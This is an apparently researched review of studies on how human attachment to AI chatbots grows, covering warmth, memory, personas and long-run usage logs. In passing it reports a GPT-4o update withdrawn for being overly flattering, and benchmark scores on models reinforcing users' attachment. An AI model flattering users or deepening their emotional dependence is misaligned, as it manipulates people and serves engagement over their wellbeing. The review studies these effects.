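With invented values of 10 for *c*₀, 50 for *K* and 0.1 for *g*, closeness reaches 26 after five conversations, 45 after 20 and almost 50 after 60. For someone who chats every weekday, most of the increase would therefore come in the first month.

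In their simplest forms, CASA predicts that users' social response to an unchanging chatbot stays constant, and habituation predicts that it weakens. Social penetration theory predicts that it grows stronger the longer they use the chatbot, and that someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude will go back to small talk because they have no history with Claude. If users were instead applying a learned script for interacting with machines, the script would carry over to Claude.

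The early evidence came from interviews with Replika users that Marita Skjuve and colleagues published in 2021 and 2022. The later study followed people over time and, according to Akbulut and colleagues, showed how continued contact could make them feel close to the chatbot and emotionally safe with it. Guingrich and Graziano cite the study for the estimate that such a relationship takes about a week of regular contact to form. These users had chosen a companion app, so their accounts can't show how common the process is.

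The theory also fits chatbots imperfectly. People grow close to one another slowly, partly because a new acquaintance may judge them or gossip. Many users don't expect that of a chatbot, so they may skip the early steps. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. People who are willing to confide from the start have less room to open up later.

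### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, analysed data from 992 people who talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model. One kept nothing from earlier days, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a questionnaire the person filled in beforehand.

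Closeness averaged about 4.2 and rose by 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. It rose at about the same rate with all three versions. Participants also described their later conversations as more intimate and made more personal disclosures in their messages.

Closeness grew just as quickly with the version of the chatbot that had no memory, which suggests that much of the process takes place in the user, who remembers what they said and that nothing bad came of it. Memory may still have encouraged people to disclose more. The number of disclosures per conversation grew by about 0.25 a session with memory and 0.16 without it, though this comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of tests.

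Something other than the disclosures may have increased closeness. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose almost exactly as fast, so people may have come to think better of it in general, as they might of any useful product. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change, so they weren't simply giving higher scores on everything each day. The topics also varied, from what makes a healthy relationship to setting boundaries with a particular person. If the more personal topics came later, conversations would have become more intimate anyway.

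In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), 89 participants used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks to discuss their troubles or try to build a friendship. A comparison group of 60 people carried on as usual. Agreement with the statement "I feel attached" to the chatbot rose by an average of 61% in the first group and 28% in the comparison group. Perceived empathy rose by 35% and 9%, respectively.

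Those percentages overstate the change. They seem to average each person's own percentage change, which gives a rise more weight than an equal fall. If one person moves from 1 to 2 on the five-point scale and another moves from 2 to 1, the average is a rise of 25%, because the first counts as a rise of 100% and the second as a fall of only 50%. The comparison group removes much of this distortion, but the remaining difference in attachment is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 64 percentage points.

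The participants also seem to have grown closer to the chatbot as an adviser rather than as a companion. By the end, they felt more comfortable than the comparison group bringing it personal struggles, stress and health worries. They felt no more comfortable seeking companionship from it, and both groups' average answer to that question was slightly negative.

### A new chatbot and an old habit

Hwang and colleagues introduced a plain new chatbot to people who already had a companion on Replika or Character.AI. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a short instruction to act as an AI companion, listen and keep its replies brief. Once a week for four weeks, participants chatted with it and rated it on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion. From the second week, the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. The study had 110 participants in the first week and 84 in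 the fourth.

The table gives the difference between the two sets of ratings for five of the measures, on seven-point scales. A positive number means people rated their own companion higher.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Human-likeness | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
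| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Over the whole month, most of the gaps between people's views of the new chatbot and their views of their own companion hardly changed. The gap in engagement was the same at the end as at the start, and the gap in human-likeness was wider in week 4 than in week 1. Hwang and colleagues conclude that, for 16 of the 22 measures, views of the new chatbot converged toward views of the companion from the third week, which is a fair description of the second half of the month.

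People rated a chatbot they had met once almost as highly on several measures as a companion they had used for over a month, which suggests that the new bond did not grow from nothing. Hwang and colleagues call this a carry-over effect, and found that people's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the new chatbot on every measure. Some of that is probably rating style, since people who give one chatbot high scores tend to give the next one high scores too. But habit also seems to play a part. People may have brought their usual way of talking to a companion into the first session, noticed in the second that this chatbot was different, and then got used to it.

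Only the recovery after week 2 could be a growing bond. Dropout may have exaggerated that recovery, because less engaged people were more likely to leave, but it can't account for all of it. Between weeks 2 and 4, the number of participants fell from 95 to 84 and the gap in attachment fell from 0.79 to 0.24. For dropout alone to explain the smaller gap, the 11 people who left would have needed an average gap of about 5 points, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 6.

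Depth of disclosure, the measure that social penetration theory is about, is the exception. The gap in depth was wide at the start and nearly halved, and depth is one of only two measures with a statistically significant steady trend over the four weeks. People seem to have applied their general attitude to companions to the new one immediately, but to have held back their secrets until they knew it better.

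Giving the same chatbot to people who had never had an AI companion would help to distinguish habit from an emotional bond. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial comparison. After four weeks with ChatGPT, people who had used companion apps before the study were more emotionally dependent on it than people who hadn't. Fang and colleagues suggest that those with earlier experience carried over an existing pattern of use. People who become attached easily may also be more likely to try companion apps.

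### One month in a trial, three months on the platform

In the four-week trial of text and voice by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They varied the voice and also randomly assigned participants to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

Participants who finished the study changed little on average. Their daily use stayed at about five minutes, which suggests that most people did only what the study paid them to do. They became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so either change could be due to the season.

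The people who chatted longest ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, and lonely people have more reason to keep talking, so this doesn't show that long use caused these outcomes.

After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people with personal topics became slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people with no set topic. If intimate talk builds bonds, they should have become the most dependent. However, people with no set topic also chatted for longer (6.0 minutes a day against 5.1), so adjusting for time removes part of any effect the topics had. Dependence is also narrower than closeness, because it means needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it, and one can be close to a friend without either.

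The comparison of text and voice fits the theory better. In text, ChatGPT disclosed about as much "about itself" as users did about themselves, and text users disclosed more than voice users. Text users also became more dependent, again after adjusting for time. In the donated histories, companion turns were more common in voice chats, but those users had chosen when to use voice.

OpenAI also studied how people used their own accounts. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for up to three months from late 2024. A language model checked each voice conversation for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as loneliness, affection or pet names, so no researcher had to read it.

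Emotional use was concentrated in a small group of users. For most of these signs, the majority of users showed them in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. The top tenth of users showed them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The users studied were among the heaviest voice users on the platform, so emotional use must have been even rarer among voice users in general.

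To measure change, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that showed a given sign, for each user with at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or sloped slightly downwards, but a small group sloped upwards. This appears to count against the idea that closeness grows with use, at least for the typical heavy user.

However, the way the study selected users makes it a weak test of whether closeness grows with repeated use. Users entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice, and people tend to use ChatGPT less after an unusually heavy day. If emotional talk is also more common on heavy days, it would decline over time even among people who were slowly growing closer to ChatGPT.

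The expected change is also small. In the donated histories, the average companion share rose by 3.4 percentage points in about 13 months, or about 0.8 points every three months. A trend line fitted to a few weeks of one person's chats could easily miss that. Chance alone would make some lines slope up and others down, so the upward slopes aren't strong evidence of growing attachment either. Phang and colleagues add that a rise could come from events in someone's life, such as a divorce, which they couldn't observe.

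### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* covers a longer period. Among the 331 people still using chatbots after about a year, the number describing companionship rose from 173 to 217, but the rise disappears when those who had stopped are included.

Even among those who continued, the change may be smaller than it looks. The study also sorted the descriptions into narrower categories, and these changed little. "Supportive companion" rose from 40.2% to 42.3%, while the category for tools and assistants fell from 43.8% to 40.5%. The larger rise comes from a count that could place one description under several types of use, and the number of people whose descriptions fit more than one type rose from 153 to 180. Someone who first wrote "fun" and a year later wrote "fun, comforting, useful" would add to the companionship total. They may have grown closer to the chatbot, or they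 may only have written a longer description.

The survey can also test whether disclosure comes before companionship. If it does, people who told their chatbots a lot at the start should have moved towards companionship afterwards. The estimate is positive but small, and could be zero (0.08 standard deviations, interval −0.02 to 0.17). How intensively people used chatbots at the start was a better predictor of both later companionship (0.32) and later disclosure (0.28). Spending a lot of time with a chatbot seems to matter more than confiding in it early on, although people who liked their chatbot more would also have used it more from the beginning.

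How long people had already used Character.AI predicted almost nothing. Longer-term users did not go on to use it more intensively or disclose more than newer users with similar habits. But everyone had used it for at least a month before the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year. If closeness grows mainly in the first weeks, the study began too late to measure it.

### Rising closeness and falling understanding

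In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. This seems to contradict *Tailored to you*, which reported rising closeness.

| Study | Chatbot | When the measurements began and ended | What changed | Who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Assigned | First to fifth daily session | Closeness rose | 90% of those who began |
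| Chandra and colleagues | Assigned | Before use to week 5 | Attachment and perceived empathy rose | 75% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Assigned | First to fourth weekly session | Most gaps widened, then narrowed | 76% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Assigned | End of week 1 to week 4 | Feeling understood fell, sadness at parting rose | 89% of recruits |
| Phang and colleagues | Chosen | Up to three months of existing use | Emotional signs mostly flat or falling | Only people with 14 or more days of use |
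| *Living with AI Companions* | Chosen | About a year of existing use | More continuing users described companionship | 37% answered both surveys |

Choice of chatbot may not explain the difference between Character.AI users and Kirk and colleagues' participants. A Character.AI user who finds one character dull can try another, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants had to keep the one they got. But closeness or attachment rose in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues, which also assigned chatbots.

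The type of conversation may explain a little more. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated policy, which gives a chatbot few chances to make anyone feel understood, while everyone in *Tailored to you* talked about their relationships. Emotional conversations made people feel better understood, by 3.5 points on average, but Kirk and colleagues report that the feeling declined in all conditions.

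The studies also measured different outcomes. Feeling understood depends on the quality of the replies, and after 15 conversations a user will have noticed some stock phrases. Confiding depends more on feeling safe, so people can keep telling their troubles to a chatbot that understands them less well than they first thought, particularly when it is available at any hour. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kirk and colleagues' measure also included how connected people felt, which is similar to closeness.

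Dropout probably matters least here. About nine in ten people stayed in each of the two trials that seem to disagree, and Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who completed all five sessions, so the rise they found occurred within the same individuals. Dropout is a bigger problem for the Character.AI survey, though most of the missing people had left Prolific, the recruitment website, and may have kept using their chatbots.

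Timing best explains how the two trials' results fit together. Akbulut and colleagues stopped measuring after five daily conversations. Kirk and colleagues first asked about feeling understood at the end of the first week, also after five conversations. People could have warmed to the chatbot at first and then slowly lost the sense that it understood them. The rise in perceived empathy that Chandra and colleagues found also fits, because they measured it against what participants thought before the study. Many participants had expected little or no emotional intelligence from a chatbot and were pleasantly surprised. During the study, the difference between their two groups did not detectably widen from week to week.

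If most of the growth happens this early, tenure alone probably can't explain a year-long rise in companion use among ChatGPT's donors. The average donor had started by early 2024 and should have passed the steep part of the curve well before mid-2025. However, the curve may start with the first personal conversation rather than the first login. In that case, someone who asked ChatGPT about spreadsheets for 18 months before first telling it about their marriage would be only at the start of the curve.

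## Models that behave more like people

How long people have used a chatbot probably can't by itself explain a year-long rise in companion use, but the CASA paradigm can if the chatbot changed while people's tendency to respond to social cues stayed the same. Someone who always confides a little in anything that sounds sympathetic will confide more when OpenAI makes ChatGPT more sympathetic. This would explain the donated histories only if the chatbot's cues became stronger and people treat a chatbot more like a companion when its cues are stronger.

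### Counting human-like behaviour

The cues most likely to have changed since 2023 are statements of feeling ("I'm so glad you told me"), empathy, follow-up questions, a natural voice and memory of earlier conversations. Voice and memory are product features, so researchers can look up when users got them, but they have to count how often the other cues appear in chatbots' replies.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called AnthroBench to measure human-like behaviour in language models. It covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states such as emotions, and relationship-building, which includes empathy and validation. A language model plays the user, opens with one of 960 prompts and talks with the chatbot for five turns.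 In one prompt, the user feels burnt out, remembers childhood as easier and asks what the chatbot enjoyed doing as a kid. Three judge models then check each of the chatbot's replies for each behaviour, which counts as present if at least two of them detect it. The exception is the use of "I" and similar pronouns, which a program counts.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances over the five turns came after the opening reply, so a test of single replies would miss much of what a user sees. One human-like reply also made another more likely in the next turn, especially for rarer behaviours such as claims of feeling.

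To test whether the counts match people's perceptions, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that showed either many or few of these behaviours. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the version with many behaviours 4 and the other 3.25. The instructions given to the model changed all the behaviours together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. People can also find a chatbot human-like without wanting its company.

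AnthroBench covers only text conversations that each start afresh, so it leaves out voice and memory. But users may partly mistake warmth for memory. Kirk and colleagues found that, among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one did.

### A point a year

The best evidence that cues grew stronger comes from Kirk and colleagues, who compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They gave each model the same 100 prompts, collected one reply to each, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The same model graded every reply, so a change of grader can't explain the rise. But single replies don't measure warmth that builds up over a conversation, and the comparison weighted all models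 equally, regardless of how many people used them.

Kirk and colleagues' other results allow a rough estimate of how an increase of one point a year would affect users. Raising the steering strength *λ* by one unit raised a reply's score by 2.39 points, though a different model graded those replies. A year of the trend therefore corresponds to about 0.4 units of *λ*. In their trial, the warm and cold versions differed by 1.5 units on average and by 14.5 points on the tool-to-friend scale. That is nearly 10 points per unit, so a year of the trend should move users about 4 points towards "friend".

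A small shift in an average, such as these four points, can greatly increase something rare. Suppose users' sense of friendship varies from turn to turn along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and a turn counts as companionship when it passes a fixed threshold. If 5.7% of turns pass the threshold at first, a shift of 4 points raises the share to about 7.8%. That would be more than half of the rise to 9.1% in the donated histories. The curve, the 25 points and the threshold are assumptions, so this shows only that the trend in models is large enough to matter.

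The estimate is also based on a linear effect of warmth, but Kirk and colleagues found a curved one. People in their trial saw the moderately warm version (*λ* = 0.5) as more of a friend than any of the other four, including the warmest. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. If warmth keeps rising at the same pace, models would reach 0.5 in roughly another half a year, and further increases might make them seem less like friends.

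Studies of more recent models use other scales, so they can't extend this trend. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. A language model played users who began with something ordinary, such as homework, and in most conversations became steadily more attached over up to 12 turns. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment). Averages ranged from 0.14 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model from xAI, with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 0.40. A second judge ranked the models in almost the same order, but its highest average was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with seven times for the first judge.

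Newer models were not consistently warmer in these tests. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82 and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.80, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.82, below its predecessor's 0.99. Models from the same company were generally more like each other than like competitors' models. The average in the 100-model trend might therefore have risen because more of the later models came from companies that favour a warm style, even if no company changed its style. Kirk and colleagues deliberately included successive versions from the same developers, which makes this less likely, but a series of ChatGPT's own models would be better evidence about ChatGPT's users.

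### Warmth that users bring out

The strength of the cues depends on the user as well as the model. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) made simulated users confide something painful and then return to everyday subjects for four turns. Immediately after the disclosure, 38 measures of the models' behaviour differed from those in conversations that had stayed light. Four turns later, 30 still differed, although the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

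In one example, a user mentioned keeping to a tight budget for a loft, and GPT-4.1 replied "Smart move!" After the user had confided in it, GPT-4.1 answered a similar remark with "It's tough when you're working hard", still consoling the user, who had returned to practical matters.

Users can also ask for warmth. In Kirk and colleagues' simulations, requests for a different manner shifted the models that had only written instructions by 3.9 to 4.5 points, more than four years' worth of the trend across models. Warm replies in a companion user's log therefore result partly from that user's requests, so a simple comparison of warm and cold conversations would overstate how much warmth changes people.

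Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with people who had given emotional support in written chats. All eight showed more empathy and validation than the human supporters did.

### A warmer persona on a live platform

Researchers have to assign warmth at random to separate its effect from users' own choices. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment, run in December 2025 on Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore. The researchers gave 9,586 newly registered users either a "relational" or a "non-relational" persona for 18 days. Both personas ran on the same model and differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every reply. The relational prompt included instructions to acknowledge the user's feelings before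 answering, to say "we" and to check how the user felt about the conversation. The non-relational prompt included instructions to give the answer first and not to use 50 words when 10 would do.

Over the whole period, users with the relational persona had 8.1% more sessions and exchanged 24.2% more messages than the other group. The table shows their lead in each six-day period.

| | Days 1–6 | Days 7–12 | Days 13–18 |
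|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3.4% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| Message exchanges | 16.2% | 56.0% | 47.9% |
| Total time in sessions (from logarithms) | 9.3% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

The lead in sessions grew, whereas it should have shrunk if warmth attracted people only while it was new. The increase was significant only at the 10% level, however, so the true effect may have been constant. Users who left counted as having no sessions, so the result isn't limited to those who stayed, as the donated histories are.

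The shrinking lead in time may come from how Li and colleagues calculated it, although it looks like a novelty effect. They averaged the logarithm of each user's total time in a period, including users who spent none. They presumably added a small constant to each total first, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. At least 43% of the combinations of user and period contained no session. Suppose that in the last period 30 of every 1,000 users return to the non-relational persona and 39 of every 1,000 to the relational one, each for 20 minutes. Total time is then 30% higher with the relational persona. But if the constant is one minute, the lead on the logarithmic measure is only 2.8%, because nearly all users in both groups spent no time.

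The large percentages for sessions also come from small numbers. An overall lead of 8.1% fits the three separate figures only if about four-fifths of all sessions were in the first six days. The average user had fewer than two sessions in 18 days. Most people evidently tried Agnes and then stopped using it, whichever persona they got, though a few more came back when they got the warmer one.

People can use a chatbot more without treating it as a companion. The relational persona also led people to create 12% more files, such as images and slide decks, which looks more like using an assistant. The closest measure of companionship is the number of later sessions that opened with a social message, which rose by 49%, while sessions that opened with a task rose by 12%. However, the chance that a user had any social sessions rose by only 1.2 percentage points, so a small number of people account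 for much of the increase.

The social category is also broad enough to include "Merry Christmas!" and "Yes, please." Each user had one continuous conversation, and any message after a 30-minute break started a new session. A user could therefore have started a social session just by coming back after lunch to answer the persona's question, "How are you feeling about the plan?"

Li and colleagues had no group with an ordinary persona, so some of the difference may come from people disliking a curt chatbot rather than liking a warm one. Even so, the experiment shows that a change of manner alone can affect whether people return. Researchers cannot isolate this part of the CASA explanation using logs from changing models.

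### Who starts the conversation

A chatbot can also increase use by writing first. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) releases the conversations of ten people with a companion app over periods of up to 120 days. These people sent at least one message on a combined 430 days. The companion wrote first on 217 of those days, the person on 207 and the app itself on 6.

A simple count of active days would record all 430 as days when someone turned to their companion. If an app starts asking "How did you sleep?" every morning, a user who previously opened it twice a week might begin answering every day. Their logged use would more than triple, though they may want no more company than before. Researchers can avoid this mistake by counting user-opened conversations separately.

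Users still choose whether to answer, and the 430 days exclude any on which the companion wrote and got no reply. Two of the ten people also account for 206 of the days, so the even split may not apply to companion apps in general.

More than half of the companion's messages came with suggested replies that the user could tap, but only 33 of the users' 12,795 messages matched a suggestion exactly. Behnam and colleagues reworded the messages to protect privacy, which may have hidden some matches.

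ChatGPT usually waits for the user to write first, so this problem probably explains little of the rise in the donated histories. Its follow-up questions are a milder version of the problem, because they can turn one remark about a bad day into six companion turns when the user may have expected only one reply.

### GPT-4o's arrival and withdrawal

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. On 7 August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but after complaints it restored the older model for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users did not choose these dates, so the changes are natural experiments of whether a warmer model makes people treat ChatGPT as a companion. If it does, companion use should have jumped soon after the launch and fallen after the withdrawal.

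The timing of GPT-4o's launch only partly fits this explanation. Companion use among the donors began to spread when the model appeared, but it kept spreading for more than a year. If people's view of a chatbot settles within a week, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a single change of model should have produced a quick rise that then levelled off. Use may have kept rising because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name. In April 2025 it withdrew one update within days because the model had become too flattering. Donors may also have chatted more, or found personal uses for ChatGPT only gradually.

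The launch also gave free users, who had been using GPT-3.5, a far more capable model, along with web search, file uploads and memory. Someone who started asking ChatGPT about a frightening diagnosis in June 2024 may have done so because the answers had improved, and then gone on to talk about their fear. OpenAI demonstrated a more natural voice mode at the launch, but most paying users did not get it until September, so it cannot explain the start of the rise.

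GPT-4o's manner in text was also similar to that of other models of its time. On AnthroBench, an August 2024 version behaved much like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, which all validated users and said "I" often. If that manner was enough to increase companionship, people who switched from older models to those rivals should also have begun to treat chatbots more as companions. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5, so their results don't show how much warmer ChatGPT became in May 2024.

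The withdrawal of GPT-4o may be a better test, because many users found GPT-5 colder although it was more capable. If companion turns fell while the model improved, better answers could not explain the drop. The complaints show that some people were attached to GPT-4o, but they do not measure how anyone's use changed. Singh and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so GPT-5's fairly low score in their tests doesn't show how much colder it was.

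Free users would provide the clearest comparison, because they could not switch back. The donated trends run to October 2025, so researchers could compare the same people's companion turns in July and September, although the end of the summer holidays might also change what people talk about. (Before-and-after comparisons like this need further safeguards.)

### Whether users wanted warmth first

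Developers may have made models warmer because users already wanted companionship, rather than warmer models creating that demand. There is some evidence that the demand came first. About a third of new users in the Agnes experiment opened with a social message, before seeing any reply from their assigned persona, though many of these messages may have been just greetings. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial also preferred a moderately warm chatbot, and the typical model has been moving towards that level.

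Kirk and colleagues suggest how developers could build a companion without planning to. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between replies in short exchanges. If raters choose the friendlier of two equally good answers about a tax form, training makes the model friendlier everywhere, including in conversations about loneliness. The raters would have wanted a pleasant answer, not necessarily a companion. In the trial, the advantage of warmth also shrank over the month, so short exchanges show warmth when it is most appealing.

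Singh and colleagues found large differences between companies' chatbots. This suggests that developers have considerable freedom in designing them, because companies that serve similar customers should have built similar chatbots if they were only following demand. The evidence is weak, though, since people who want a flirtatious or a businesslike chatbot may choose their company accordingly.

The randomised experiments answer part of the objection by showing that warmth had effects of its own, although developers may well have added it in response to demand. Researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so users' earlier wishes cannot explain why those with a warm version saw it more as a friend, or why those with the relational persona came back more often.

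Those effects may include more demand for AI companionship. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who were sadder when their conversations ended were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and the link was stronger with warmer versions. So even if companion use in the logs rose before a warmer model came out, an earlier model could have encouraged users to want company they hadn't wanted at the start.

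## Telling the causes apart in long-run logs

Between 2023 and 2025, ChatGPT changed while its users became more experienced and new people joined, so a rising average can't show which of these raised companion use. Logs that follow the same people for years can separate some of these causes, though this is harder than it may seem.

### Tenure and date advance together

A user's companion share in a given month can be written as the sum of the person's own baseline, an effect of tenure and an effect of date. If both effects are straight lines, then

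share = *a* + *bT* + *cD*

Here *T* is the number of years the person has used ChatGPT, *D* is the number of years since January 2024, and *a* is the baseline. The share rises by *b* percentage points per year of use, and by *c* percentage points per calendar year because of anything that reaches all users together, such as a new model.

Suppose someone starts using ChatGPT in January 2024 with a companion share of 4% and reaches 7% a year later. *T* and *D* have both grown by one, so *b* + *c* = 3. Perhaps closeness added three points and ChatGPT's changes added nothing, or the other way round. Or the person may have tired of ChatGPT, which lowered the share by two points, while warmer models raised it by five. More months of the same person's chats would only make the estimate of *b* + *c* more precise.

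Adding people who started later doesn't separate the effect of date from the effect of tenure, even though newcomers have a different tenure on any given date. Suppose a newcomer starts in January 2025 at 7% and reaches 10% a year later. A date effect of three points a year would produce this, since ChatGPT was already warmer when the newcomer started. But so would closeness that added three points per year of use, if the people who joined in 2025 were more inclined to companionship to begin with. Both explanations predict all four numbers exactly.

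The formula can also include a cohort effect, *dS*, where *S* is the user's start date. Because *D* = *S* + *T*, adding any number to *b* and *d* and subtracting it from *c* leaves every predicted share unchanged, however many users the log covers. Researchers who study ageing have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, year and year of birth.

However, only the straight-line parts are inseparable. If companion use jumps in the same week among people in their third month and people in their eighteenth, tenure is a poor explanation. The trends in the donated histories can't show whether this happened, because Karnam and colleagues plotted all the donors together.

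An assumption can also separate the causes. If closeness stops growing after six months or so, as the studies of assigned chatbots suggest it might, any later trend in a person's share must come from the date. Or one could assume that people who joined in 2023 and 2025 were alike, and compare their first months. Matching the two groups on age, sex and country would make that assumption more believable, though they could still differ in loneliness.

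### The pattern each cause should leave

The table shows what each cause would do if it acted alone.

| Cause | One user's share over time | First-month share of later newcomers | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chatting, same social response | Flat | Same as before | More people have at least one companion turn, in step with their number of conversations |
| Novelty | Highest at the start, with bumps after new features | Same | The decline starts again with a new chatbot |
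| Closeness that grows with use | Rises, fastest in the early months | Same | Depends on months of use, whatever the date |
| Warmer models | Jumps when the user gets the model | Higher after the release | People still waiting for the model don't change |
| Different newcomers | Flat | Higher | Newcomers and older users differ even with the same model |
| Selective dropout | Flat | Same | People who leave had lower shares beforehand |
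| Drifting labels | Jumps when ChatGPT's replies change | Higher after the change | The jump vanishes when the labelling model can't see the replies |

A warmer model and a shift in how conversations are labeled would both make the measured share of companion use jump for all users on the same day, so breaking the data down by tenure or cohort cannot separate the two causes.

### One average, two histories

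Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot and treat it as a companion in an average of 6% of their turns. A year later their average has fallen to 5%, but another 100 people have joined, with an average of 13%. The overall average has risen by half, to 9%, even though there may have been no increase in any individual's share.

Suppose instead that the newcomers are just like the early users, and that a warmer model adds three percentage points to everyone's share. The early users go from 6% to 9% and the newcomers arrive at 9%, so the overall average again rises from 6% to 9%.

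| | Early users, first year | Early users, second year | Newcomers, second year | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different newcomers | 6% | 5% | 13% | 6% → 9% |
| Warmer model | 6% | 9% | 9% | 6% → 9% |

Following the early users separately distinguishes the two histories, because their share falls by one percentage point in one and rises by three in the other. Comparing old and new users in the second year alone would be less informative. The gap between 5% and 13% could be a novelty effect, since old users would also have a lower share than new ones if people started at 13% and lost interest. Ruling that out requires data from the early users' first months.

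Even though the share fell from 6% to 5%, a warmer model might have added three points while fading novelty took away four. In that case, the newcomers' 13% would also include three points from the model. So a cause that raises shares may still be present even if no one's share rises overall.

Dropout can produce the same average without any newcomers. If half of the first 100 people have a share of 3% and half have 9%, the average is 6%. If everyone in the 3% group leaves, the average rises to 9%.

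Newcomers could have produced the whole trend in the donated histories only if they differed greatly from earlier users, so some change within individuals is likely. The histories average 714 days in length, with a standard deviation of 293 days. If the donors' start dates roughly follow a bell curve and the average history ends in October 2025, about three-quarters of the donors had started by May 2024. Those who started later would then make up about a quarter of the average in mid-2025. If the earlier users' companion share had stayed at 5.7%, the newcomers would have needed a share of about 19%, more than three times as high, to lift the average to 9.1%.

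### Copilot users who hardly changed

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, did much of this breakdown for Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search engine chatbot. They used English-language conversations from January to September 2024. The data didn't mark anyone's first conversation, so they removed everyone who was active in the first three months and treated the rest as new users. They followed 11,905 people for up to six months.

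Most Copilot users are active on only a few days, so Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another 250 or so with at least 50 active days. They split each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. Separately, they drew about 1,000 conversations a day from all new users to see how the whole population was changing.

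Across the population, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed much less; their sentences, for example, grew 6% to 10% longer. Overall, the population's shifts were about three times as large as those within individuals, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

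Hicke and Tomlinson looked for the source of the population's shifts by comparing people with only one to four active days, grouped by when they had started. These people had little time to learn anything, yet the later starters differed from the earlier ones in the same direction as the population had shifted. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that newcomers with different habits drove the trends.

This is good evidence against learning with use. It is weaker evidence that the newcomers were a different kind of people, because someone who started in September also used a different Copilot from someone who started in April. If product changes affect everyone, the nearly flat trends among longer-term users count against product changes as the explanation. But people may explore a new chatbot only in their first few days and then stick to what they know. Product changes would then affect mainly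 newcomers, and the logs would look the same as if different kinds of people had joined.

The types of conversation closest to companionship became slightly less common with use. Small talk made up 2.4% of light users' conversations and about 1.5% of heavy users', and its share fell a little as heavy users kept using Copilot. Heavy users also had fewer "open-ended discovery" conversations, which include chatting or playing with the chatbot out of boredom or curiosity, even though these were becoming more common in the population as a whole. This matches the worked example, in which the average rises while the shares among established users fall.

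Neither category measures whether users treat the chatbot as a companion, though. The small-talk label applied only if a conversation fitted none of the other topics. If someone told Copilot about a frightening diagnosis because they had no one else to tell, the conversation would count under health.

People who became heavy Copilot users already differed from light users in their earliest conversations. Someone who compared the two groups in a single month might wrongly conclude that heavy use had caused the difference, when it had mostly been there from the start.

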